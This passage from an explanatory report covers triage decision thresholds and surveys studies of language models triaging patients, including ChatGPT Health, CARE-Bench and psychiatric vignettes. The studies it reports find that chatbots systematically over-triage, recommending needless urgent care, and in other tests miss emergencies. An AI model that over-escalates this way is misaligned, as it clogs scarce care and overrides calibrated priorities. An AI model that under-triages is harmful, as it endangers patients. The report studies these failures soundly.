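With these numbers the threshold is 0.45 / 0.50, or 90%. If casualty C were the only other person waiting, C_over would be 0.15, C_under would be 0.35, and the threshold would be 30%. With nobody else waiting, over-triage would do no harm, and any chance of a bleed would justify treating A. At an estimated 40% chance of a bleed, A therefore goes first when only C is waiting, but not when B is there too. Scarcity raises the threshold because it increases C_over, as time spent on A takes more from the others, and reduces C_under, as someone else benefits from the time if A is passed over.

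*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) set out this reasoning for doctors deciding whether to treat a suspected disease. In everyday care the threshold is usually low, because a needless referral does far less harm than a missed emergency. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a missed emergency is ten times as harmful as a needless referral, which puts the threshold at one in eleven, or about 9%. They argue that no single ratio is correct, since a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably choose differently.

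A system has such a ratio even if its designers never chose one. Yamin and colleagues infer it from the probability at which a system starts to call cases urgent. Some designers set the penalties explicitly. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of language models on triage in Nigerian primary care, assigns a penalty of 20 to treating an emergency patient locally and 3 to urgently referring a patient who could have stayed. The 3 reflects the strain that needless referrals put on larger hospitals. If local treatment and urgent referral were the only options, the threshold for referral would be a 3/23, or 13%, probability of an emergency.

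The harm from delay also depends on how quickly each possible injury gets worse. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) describes a program for trauma scenes that combines the probability of each injury with a curve of survival against delay. In one case, the program gives a probability of 0.1 for bleeding inside the skull. Suppose an hour's delay lowers the chance of survival by 0.4 with such a bleed and by 0.02 without one. The delay lowers the expected chance of survival by 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.058. Most of that drop comes from the possible bleed, even though the patient probably doesn't have one.

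Fixed capacity limits where the threshold can be set. With thirty casualties and four ambulances, each carrying one person, the cutoff falls after the fourth-ranked casualty. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) tested 9,000 configurations of a method for choosing whom to help under a hard limit. In 80.8% of them, the limit, not the ethical weighting, determined the cutoff.

START sends immediate patients first, no matter how few ambulances there are. *ReSTART* (2014) proposes a version that shifts priority towards delayed patients as ambulances run short. Delayed patients start with a good chance of survival, but they may deteriorate and lose that chance if they have to wait until every immediate patient has left.

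### Targets in trauma care

Trauma services usually set limits on the two error rates instead of stating how bad each error is. In the United States, *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives a target of no more than 5% of seriously injured patients ending up in a hospital without a trauma centre (under-triage). No more than 35% of patients with minor or moderate injuries should go to a trauma centre needlessly (over-triage). A review it cites found 14 to 34% under-triage and 12 to 31% over-triage, so services met the over-triage target but missed the under-triage target by a wide margin.

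The guideline does not cover mass-casualty incidents, where over-triage does more harm because ambulances are scarce.

Even the meaning of "5%" is disputed. *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index* cites criticism that the Cribari matrix, a common way of calculating the rates, understates under-triage when most injuries are minor. Suppose crews assess 1,000 people, 100 of them seriously injured, and send 700 to ordinary hospitals, including 30 of the seriously injured. They missed 30% of the serious cases, but the Cribari matrix divides 30 by 700, which gives about 4% and meets the target.

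Counts of errors are more useful for choosing a threshold because they can be compared directly with how much worse one kind of error is than the other. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria* studied three years of trauma-team alarms at a Swiss hospital. Dropping the accident-type criterion for car and truck passengers would have avoided 257 needless alarms and missed eight additional serious cases, or about 32 alarms avoided per missed case. Tightening the consciousness criterion would have avoided 28 needless alarms and missed nine serious cases, or about three per missed case. A hospital that considers a missed case ten times as bad as a needless alarm should make the first change and reject the second.

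People may also drift away from a threshold they have adopted. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) followed 281,268 injured patients in a regional trauma system. Under-triage fell by 15.2% when new criteria took effect, then rose by 2.4% a year over the next five years. A program would keep applying the threshold it was given, even if the patients or the number of ambulances had changed.

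### When the choice depends on values

If treatment would raise A's chance of survival to 0.8, "save the most" and "treat the worst first" both favour A. If it would raise A's chance only to 0.7, the two principles conflict. Treating B and C adds more expected survivors, but A is still the most likely to die without help.

A program can look for such conflicts by varying the weights. Let w be the weight on a gain in A's chance of survival, compared with an equal gain for B or C. A weight of 1 treats everyone the same, and a weight of 2 counts a gain for the worst-off person double. The program puts A first if

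w × (A's gain) > 0.45

When A's gain is 0.5, A comes first for any weight w above 0.9. If all reasonable weights lie between 1 and 2, they favour A and the program can proceed. When the gain is 0.4, A comes first only if w is above 1.125. A medic who counts everyone equally would then treat B and C, while one who gives the worst-off even 13% extra weight would treat A.

By the same calculation, for any weight from 1 to 2, A comes first if A's chance with treatment is above 0.75, and B and C come first if it is below 0.525. The contested cases lie between those values, where the choice depends on the weight.

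The test depends on a well-chosen range of weights, and choosing that range is a value judgement that someone must have the authority to make. For example, raising the maximum weight to 3 would lower the bottom of the contested band to 0.45. A single weight also cannot represent some moral views, such as the view that casualties with similar claims should have equal chances in a lottery. Finally, the program may flag a case only because its estimate for A is poor.

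### Whether to check again

Suppose A's chance of survival with treatment is either 0.8 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average is 0.7, so a medic who wants the most survivors would treat B and C, adding 0.45 expected survivors. Now suppose a check can reveal which value is correct without delaying treatment. Half the time the medic would treat A and add 0.5, and half the time the medic would treat B and C and add 0.45. The average is 0.475, so the check adds 0.025 expected survivors. If the check does delay treatment, it is worth making only if the delay reduces expected survivors by less than 0.025, or about 0.8 percentage points of survival for each of the three casualties.

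Here the medic can't make the check personally. Treating A takes all ten minutes, so even a one-minute examination would leave too little time to treat A, whatever the result. The information has to come from another source, such as a robot that examined A before the medic arrived.

An unreliable check is worth much less. If it is right 80% of the time, a good result raises A's expected chance with treatment to 0.76. Treating A then adds 0.46, barely more than treating B and C, and the value of the check falls from 0.025 to 0.005. A check that is right 75% of the time or less is worth nothing, because no result could change the medic's choice. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* expresses this idea as two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one, and test only in between.

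Checking how urgent each case is becomes more valuable as the number of patients grows. *Patient Triage and Prioritization Under Austere Conditions* (Sun, Argon and Ziya, 2017) models a lone carer who can either examine a patient to find out or start treating straight away. Examining someone delays everyone, but the delay is worthwhile when there are many patients, because an urgent patient at the back of a long queue would otherwise wait far too long. If there are only a few, nobody will wait long, so the carer should just treat them. In one of the paper's examples, the best choice switches at four patients.

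Studies of survival contradict the model's assumption that the harm from waiting grows steadily with time. Sun and colleagues therefore tested policies derived from the model in simulations with more realistic survival curves, and some of the policies performed consistently well. If a robot examines the patients, the medic loses little or no treatment time, so checks should be worthwhile even with few patients.

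### When the probabilities are unreliable

These calculations assume that the stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. Yamin and colleagues found that the language models they tested were good at ranking patients by risk, but most were poorly calibrated. They propose choosing the threshold from locally reviewed cases. If half the patients a model rates at 20% turn out to need emergency care, a hospital that wants to act at 50% can set the cutoff at 20%. This works as long as the relation between estimates and outcomes stays stable, which is hard to count on in a disaster.

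If the engineers trust only a range of values, they can use minimax regret. Regret is the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice in hindsight would have achieved. Under this rule, the engineers pick the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose A's chance with treatment is between 0.6 and 0.95, and nobody knows which values in that range are more likely. Treating A then adds between 0.3 and 0.65, while treating B and C adds 0.45. The largest regret is 0.15 for treating A and 0.20 for treating B and C, so the rule favors treating A. A more pessimistic rule, which compares only the worst outcomes, would favor treating B and C, because 0.45 is more than the 0.3 that treating A adds at worst.

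In this example, minimax regret gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range, although it seems to avoid probabilities. A comes first if the midpoint is above 0.75. Lowering the top of the range from 0.95 to 0.85 would reverse the choice, so someone still has to judge which values are plausible.

Another weakness is that adding a plan the rule would never pick can change who gets treated, which seems hard to justify. For example, a third plan might add nothing if A would respond well and 0.55 if A would respond badly. Its largest regret is 0.65, so the rule would never pick it. But adding it raises the largest regret for treating A from 0.15 to 0.25, so the rule switches from treating A to treating B and C.

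### Prediction sets and their guarantee

In conformal prediction, a program reports a set of possible answers and controls how often the set leaves out the correct one. Suppose engineers know the correct categories of 99 past patients. Each patient's score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct category. The engineers use the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. For a new patient, the program includes every category whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

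If the cutoff is 0.8, the set includes every category with a probability of at least 0.2. A patient with probabilities of 0.55 for immediate, 0.30 for delayed and 0.15 for minor would get the set {immediate, delayed}.

The method requires the new patient to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, which means that all orderings of the 100 patients are equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the cutoff. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) gives the general guarantee:

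P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α

Here Xₙ₊₁ stands for the new patient's readings, Yₙ₊₁ for the correct category, C for the set and α for the permitted error rate (0.1 in the example). The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model produces large sets.

The 90% guarantee holds on average across patients. If 90 of 100 casualties are easy to classify and ten have hidden internal bleeding, a program could include the correct category for all 90, miss it for all ten, and still reach 90%.

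Coverage also changes with the mix of patients, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows. Suppose the sets include the correct category for 70% of immediate patients and 95% of everyone else. If a fifth of patients are immediate, overall coverage is 90%. At a bombing where three-fifths are immediate, it falls to 80%. Engineers can reweight the earlier cases to match a new mix if they know it in advance, but nobody knows the mix of injuries in the next disaster.

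Larger changes can break the guarantee. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) took programs that predict kidney disease and tested them on patients from a different database. Coverage was 22 to 25%, against a target of 90%. Two of the programs gave a single answer for at least 99% of these patients, which made them look certain, but they were wrong about three-quarters of the time. The paper recommends tracking coverage to detect changes in conditions, but this requires the true diagnoses, which after a disaster usually arrive once triage is over.

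Engineers can protect each category by calibrating it separately, but the prediction sets may then become too large to be useful. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) did this when predicting premature birth from electrical recordings of the womb. The sets included the true outcome close to 90% of the time, but 72.7% of them contained both possible outcomes.

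A program can also take a harmful action when its set of possible answers includes the correct one. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, give the example of software that lists melanoma as a possible diagnosis but still sends the patient to routine follow-up. They added a penalty for harmful actions in cases that are probably severe. On chest X-rays, the share of severe cases that received no action fell from 4.68% to 0.54%, but the average loss from the program's choices, on a scale that clinicians helped to set, rose from 0.391 to 1.181. Always taking the cautious action would have produced an average loss of 2.935.

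Li and Yu also show how many cases such a claim requires. Their software made no harmful errors on 42 cases of one skin cancer, but after they corrected for testing many versions, the true error rate could still have been as high as 21.6%. Even a test of a single version would need 59 severe cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. Few disaster datasets contain that many suitable patients.

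### When to hand a case to a person

The simplest rule is to hand over to a person any case whose prediction set contains more than one category. This wastes people's time when every category in the set leads to the same action. For one melanoma image, Li and Yu's software returned two possible skin cancers, but both justified the urgent specialist pathway, so the uncertainty was no reason to delay the referral. In triage, a better rule would be to hand over a case only if choosing between the remaining categories would change who gets the next medic or ambulance.

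A system could instead hand over cases when its confidence is low. This fails if the system is confident when it is badly wrong. *ELICITED* (2026) tested language models on emergency-department triage. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they severely under-triaged patients, but some other models did not.

Neither rule accounts for whether a person would decide better. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) describes a line of research on models that decide some cases and leave the rest to human experts. In triage, this means handing over a case when the expected benefit of a person's judgement outweighs the harm from waiting for it. A medic who can press on a casualty's belly may learn something that the robot can't. In a contested case, the medic may know no more about the patients than the robot does, but may have the authority to choose between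 values.

If the system gives a medic only a set such as {immediate, delayed}, the medic can't tell how likely each category is, which they would need to know to apply a threshold. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) finds no clear account of how such sets affect people's decisions compared with other ways of presenting uncertainty. For triage, it therefore seems safer to also pass on the probabilities and the reason the system stopped.

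A supervisor's time limits how many cases a machine can hand over, just as it limits how many decisions the supervisor can veto. If a machine at a large disaster handed over 72.7% of casualties, the same share as in the study of premature birth, the supervisor would have a second queue to triage.

### When nobody is free

Waiting is usually a bad choice. Suppose A's chance with treatment is 0.7 and the system can't determine whether to favour A or the larger expected number of survivors. Treating A gives 0.05 fewer expected survivors than treating B and C, while leaving all three untreated for the ten minutes gives 0.45 fewer. Even a thirty-second wait for a supervisor's answer rules out treating A. In Sun and colleagues' model, too, it is never best for the carer to stand idle while patients wait.

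Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system ask users for their priorities when these are unclear, or else apply a clearly stated default that puts safety first. For a single patient, that default is to send them to hospital. No such default exists when A, B and C need the same medic, because sending the medic to A as a precaution leaves B and C without treatment. Marking every doubtful case as immediate would only lengthen the list of immediate patients, and someone would still have to decide whom the medic treats first.

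In that situation, the system can hand over a case by assigning a provisional priority, acting on it at once and marking the case for the first person who becomes available. It can keep measuring in the meantime and change the priority if the patient gets worse. This works well for the order of a queue, which a supervisor can still change, but badly once an ambulance has left or a medic has spent time on a patient.

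People have to set the priorities for irreversible decisions before the disaster. An emergency service could decide in advance that gains for the worst-off count one and a half times as much, and have the system apply that weight whenever no supervisor answers in time. In the example, A's weighted gain would be 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, which is more than 0.45, so the medic would go to A. The system should record the weight and the estimates it used so the service can later check whether it still agrees with the choice.

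## How language models triage from incomplete descriptions

Kim and colleagues' program learned from trauma records, and Team Chiron's network relied on experts' rules. A general-purpose language model needs neither. Developers train it to continue text, then tune it to give answers that people prefer. Anyone can describe a patient to it in ordinary words and ask how urgent the case is.

Unless someone tells a language model how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral, its answers reflect whatever balance between the two its training produced. It also has no sensors, so its information about the patient comes only from what people tell it, including their answers to any questions it asks.

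*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who reports a headache that began yesterday but doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. A model could fail her in four ways. It may not know what a sudden onset means (a failure of knowledge), or it may know but never ask how the pain began (a failure of questioning). It may report 95% certainty of a tension headache from one sentence (a failure of confidence). Or it may sensibly put the chance of a bleed at 5%, but treat that as too low to justify sending her to hospital (a failure of threshold). She gets the same bad advice each time, but the remedies differ, because more medical training could correct the first failure but not the last.

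### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Their log lists the underlying model as GPT-5-mini with reasoning. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results, and one with only symptoms and history. They presented each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. Each of the 960 responses had to include one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

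Three physicians set the reference answers using clinical guidelines. They chose a single level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest. The table shows the results for the vignettes with a single correct answer.

| Correct answer | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | n/a | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
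| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | n/a |

The 35% and 48% are therefore accuracies, and the corresponding failure rates are 65% and 52%.

All 64 emergency responses concern either a worsening asthma attack, which accounts for 28 of the 33 misses, or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. In the asthma vignette with measurements, a 36-year-old has wheezed for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and can exhale at only about 60% of the usual peak rate. ChatGPT Health repeatedly noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

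In some of the missed ketoacidosis cases, the tool named the condition correctly and still advised waiting. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest in the published peer review file that it confused ketoacidosis with ordinary high blood sugar, which would be a gap in its knowledge. But too high a threshold for advising immediate care would have produced the same answers.

The researchers later added four emergencies with unmistakable signs: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 of these cases to the emergency department. Pooling them with the original 64 would lower the miss rate from 52% to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the test includes. However, the researchers ran the added cases more than two weeks later, possibly on an updated version of the tool. One reviewer also noted that most of the 16 variations hardly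 affected the answers, so the 960 responses provide much less evidence than 960 different patients would.

A remark playing down the symptoms had no significant effect when only one answer was correct. When two were acceptable, 13.3% of responses shifted to a different triage level with the remark, compared with 3.3% without it. Only 21 of the 40 shifts, counting those with and without the remark, were towards less urgent care, which suggests that the tool was not simply giving in to reassurance. Only three of the 480 responses to these vignettes fell below the acceptable range, so nearly all of the downward shifts ended on a level the physicians had accepted. At a disaster, such a shift could still determine who gets the next ambulance.

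Including measurements raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly by reducing overestimates of urgency. Accuracy rose from 4.7% to 65.6% for patients who could stay at home, but fell from 53.1% to 43.8% for emergencies. ChatGPT Health missed none of the 16 ketoacidosis cases that listed only symptoms, but it missed five of the 16 that also included laboratory results and cited some of the normal values as reassuring.

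### How the answer format changed the result

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a British medical news site, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The study's prompt restricted the tool to the information in the message and required it to choose a single letter, even if it would normally ask questions first.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much such instructions matter. They first gave 17 scenarios of their own to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style instructions and 70.1% when the models answered ordinary messages in their own words. The effect was much larger for one asthma case. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and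 in all 25 when it answered freely. Gemini 3 Flash went from six to 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from none to 25. Both Claude models recommended emergency care in every run in both formats. No other single instruction, including the ban on questions, had an effect comparable to that of requiring a letter.

The paper's first version, from March, reported only this experiment, and its title attributed the problem to the format rather than the models. The researchers then ran Ramaswamy and colleagues' 60 vignettes through GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 and the same Claude and Gemini models. The results led them to narrow their claim.

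| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, the models did better when they had to choose a letter. In the free-text misses, they typically advised the patient to see someone the same day. When the ketoacidosis case listed only symptoms, they told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. Two language models judged the answers by turning each plan into a letter. They were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it, so they often scored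 these plans as "within 24–48 hours".

Whether such a plan is a mistake depends on what happens next. A patient who has a meter and uses it may lose only a few minutes, but one who goes to bed without checking could die. In 60% of free-text answers, the model's advice to seek more urgent care depended on information it didn't have.

Requiring a model to answer with a letter is a more realistic test of an autonomous triage system than of a chatbot, because the triage system has to assign a category. Not letting the model ask questions is less realistic, since a medic or robot could often find the missing fact.

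Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, so they have not shown that its 52% miss rate was wrong. They used only one of the 16 conditions, so the matching figure from the original data is one miss in four, not 52%. They also note that each format produced new answers, so the comparison can't separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it.

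The reference answer for asthma is also disputed. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite guidelines under which the patient's raised carbon dioxide and poor airflow indicate impending respiratory failure. A physician who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the patient had to go to the emergency department. If that physician is right, 28 of the 33 original misses were acceptable answers.

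### Where models set the threshold

The same vignettes can help separate a model's estimates from its recommendations. Yamin and colleagues asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They tested two models from OpenAI (GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4), two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5) and two from DeepSeek (V4 Pro and V4 Flash), each at three levels of reasoning. The models they highlight had AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99, which means these models nearly always gave a randomly chosen emergency case a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency case.

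ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of these emergencies and needlessly referred about 10% of the other patients. By default, the other model families caught 94 to 100% and needlessly referred 12 to 28%. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the tool's under-triage came from its threshold for referring patients. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals.

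But a lower threshold normally adds some needless referrals, and there were none here, so the model had probably not been applying one consistent threshold. At the same rate of needless referral, GPT-5-mini's probabilities would also have allowed more emergencies to be caught than ChatGPT Health caught, and a different threshold alone could not close that gap. Because these emergencies are the same asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes, the high AUCs are weak evidence of how well the models rank other conditions. When the researchers added the four textbook emergencies and the cases on the border between urgent and emergency care, the AUCs were 0.88 to 0.94.

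Models don't always follow a stated priority precisely. GPT-5.4 followed the requested cost ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. The Claude models moved in the right direction, but less than instructed. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models changed little with reasoning off or minimal.

In psychiatric triage, chatbots mostly made the opposite mistake and overestimated urgency. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, used 112 vignettes at four levels of urgency, each presented in one message containing all the relevant facts. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6; GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4; Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro; Grok-3 and Grok-4; DeepSeek-V3.2; Llama 4 Maverick; Mistral Large 2512; and Qwen3-235B-A22B. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence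 interval 1.8 to 15.9%), each time recommending care within 24–48 hours. The other 763 of their 786 errors were over-triage. They correctly classified only 19.6% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week, fewer than the 25% expected from random guessing.

The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in similar ways but set different thresholds between urgency levels. Weilnhammer and colleagues fitted a rule for each chatbot that relabelled its answers. When they applied the rules to newly worded messages about the same patients, accuracy improved and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies. This suggests that the errors came partly from where the chatbots set their thresholds, although the researchers did not test the rules on new patients.

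Over-triage may send someone at home to hospital unnecessarily. At a disaster, the same bias would fill the immediate category with people who could wait. All these tests present one patient at a time, so they don't measure whether a model would raise its threshold as ambulances ran out.

A model's caution may also carry over from one kind of task to another. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 people with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Max and Grok 4. Participants steered a drone, triaged patients and invested money. In each task they rated the danger and chose what to do, so the researchers could compare how cautiously participants acted at a given level of perceived danger. Five models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, took the most risk with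 the drone and the least in the other two.

The models also spanned a narrower range of caution than the people did. This comparison is weak, because a group of six will usually span a narrower range than a group of a hundred. Still, if every hospital in a region used the same model, they would all have the same threshold, whereas their nurses' thresholds would differ.

### Whether stated confidence reveals mistakes

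A system could hand over uncertain cases if its stated confidence fell when it was likely to be wrong. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 under-triaged emergencies, but 95.6% of all their ratings were high. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, there would still be about a 35% chance that all 23 errors came with high ratings. The result therefore shows that the ratings were nearly useless for finding errors, but not that the chatbots were more confident when they were wrong.

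ChatGPT Health gave its confidence as percentages, which varied more but did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its average confidence was 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant link between confidence and accuracy when they compared answers to the same vignette. The small overall difference seems to arise because some vignettes were harder than others.

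Missing information should also make a model less confident. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. The model recognised that it could not yet decide in 5.2% of answers when the history was complete, and in only 13.8% when it was 20% complete. The most encouraging evidence is still from *ELICITED*, which found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made severe errors.

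Asking several models and looking for disagreement may not reveal mistakes either. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, found that six models agreed more with one another than with the reference answers. If the models make the same mistakes, their agreement can falsely reassure a supervisor.

### Asking for missing facts and using the answers

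In *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested whether models recognise when they need to ask for more information. The researchers rebuilt 500 cases from medical conversations and online consultations, revealing each patient's story in up to three stages. At each stage, the right action was to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, a non-urgent visit or urgent care. They tested 11 models on 269 stages, first with only the patient's words and then with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

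When the right action was to ask a question, the models asked one 19.0% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Most often, they recommended a non-urgent visit instead. In the table, "needless care" means recommending a visit when the model should have asked a question or suggested self-care.

| Model | Urgent cases missed, without → with instruction | Needless care, without → with instruction |
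|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.7% → 23.5% | 61.8% → 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% → 13.7% | 34.1% → 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.9% → 11.8% | 56.1% → 57.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% → 9.8% | 43.1% → 56.9% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 5.9% → 19.6% | 64.2% → 59.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% → 37.3% | 6.5% → 14.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 37.3% → 25.5% | 44.7% → 68.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 25.5% → 21.6% | 16.3% → 43.1% |
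| Qwen3-32B | 17.6% → 19.6% | 45.5% → 51.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | 23.5% → 27.5% | 44.7% → 55.3% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 86.3% → 56.9% | 30.9% → 44.7% |

With the instruction, nine of the 11 models recommended unnecessary care more often, but only six missed fewer urgent cases. The test included 51 urgent stages, so a difference of two percentage points represents one of them.

The figures for asking may be somewhat too low because Hua and colleagues capped answers at about 225 words, and models often put their questions last. For example, when a user wrote only that they felt dizzy, ChatGPT gave self-care advice and a long list of danger signs before asking anything. The cap may have affected 14.3% of answers without the instruction and 4.0% with it. GPT-5.5 also helped write the cases and classified every answer, although two human reviewers agreed with 85% and 95% of its classifications in a sample.

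No model in CARE-Bench received replies to its own questions. To test whether models use later facts, Srirag and colleagues showed them successively longer parts of conversations between nurses and patients. They tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, two sizes of Gemma 4 (E4B and 31B) and two of Qwen 3.5 (9B and 27B). Given the complete written record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 for agreement with the reference answers, on a version of kappa that penalises large errors more heavily. In 50 conversations where the models could choose when to decide, Gemma 4 31B scored highest, at 0.295. Three clinicians who read the same conversations scored between 0.89 and 0.94 and tended to wait longer before deciding.

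The models' answers depended largely on the first four turns, in which the patient explained the reason for the visit. Removing later turns made almost no difference. Yet Claude and GPT could list danger signs from those later turns when Srirag and colleagues asked for them. The models had the facts and could pick out the important ones, but did not use them to set the priority, so a model with this flaw could ask excellent questions and still choose the wrong category.

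The CARE-Bench results are less discouraging. With the short instruction, average accuracy was 73.9% at the final stage of each case, compared with 58.4% across all stages. Part of that gap may arise because final stages have a different mix of correct answers. Srirag and colleagues' comparison with clinicians is also limited because language models wrote the 50 conversations, although conversations written by clinicians produced the same plateau.

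The earliest large trial with real users points to a similar gap between models' knowledge and their performance in conversation. Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all now old, with 1,298 members of the public. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when they received the full text, but people who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Those users did no better than a control group without these models. Sometimes a model named the right condition but the user left it out of their final answer, so users' choices also contributed to the result. An autonomous system wouldn't need a user to choose the final answer, but someone would still have to describe the patient.

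### What instructions, rules and training change

Some instructions do help. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the patient needed care. With these instructions, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy and GPT-5.4 reached 88.3%, the highest in the study, though from a single run. In Srirag and colleagues' conversations, the four larger models did no better with extended reasoning, a request to plan first, or a majority vote over five answers.

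Developers can also give a model explicit triage rules. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a system that combines GPT-5.2 with external rules. The system answered 49 of 50 scenarios correctly (98%), while two earlier prompting methods on the same model got 70% and 58%. With so few scenarios, the system's true accuracy could be as low as 89%.

In a much larger test on hospital records, a tool with added rules did worse than a prompted model. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, compared the two on 10,030 emergency-department cases, using the Emergency Severity Index. The prompted model, GPT-5.2, matched the reference level in 57.5% of cases and under-triaged 13.1%. The tool with added rules, which relied partly on the older GPT-4o, matched it in 42.8% and under-triaged 29.8%. Because the tools also used different models, the comparison can't show that the rules caused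 the worse results.

In 20 repeats of each of 40 cases, the tool with rules chose the same level for a given case every time, while GPT-5.2 gave its most common answer 85% of the time. A supervisor who judged the tools by their consistency would have picked the less accurate one. For patients with injuries, GPT-5.2 was right 58.9% of the time and under-triaged 14.2% of them. It also gave 67.1% of the most urgent patients too low a level, though almost always by one level.

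There is less evidence about training. Of the two medical models in CARE-Bench, MedGemma performed about as well as the general ones, while HuatuoGPT-o1 missed most urgent cases even with the instruction. Newer models are not reliably better either. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer chatbots in four families. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for Gemini Pro and 6.8 for Grok, but fell by 5.4 for Claude Sonnet and 2.7 for GPT-5. The newer Gemini Pro caught slightly fewer emergencies than the older one, despite being much more accurate overall.

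None of these studies tested GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. Many of the vignettes are public, so researchers could run most of the same cases on these newer models, but the models may have seen those vignettes in training. Hua and colleagues keep about half of their test cases private for this reason.

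## Modelling how a person decides, and making a system follow it

Every language model that triages patients strikes some balance between competing values, usually one that nobody chose. DARPA's In the Moment programme proposes to choose that balance deliberately. Its researchers measure how a trusted person decides in contested cases, then make a system decide the same way.

### The In the Moment programme

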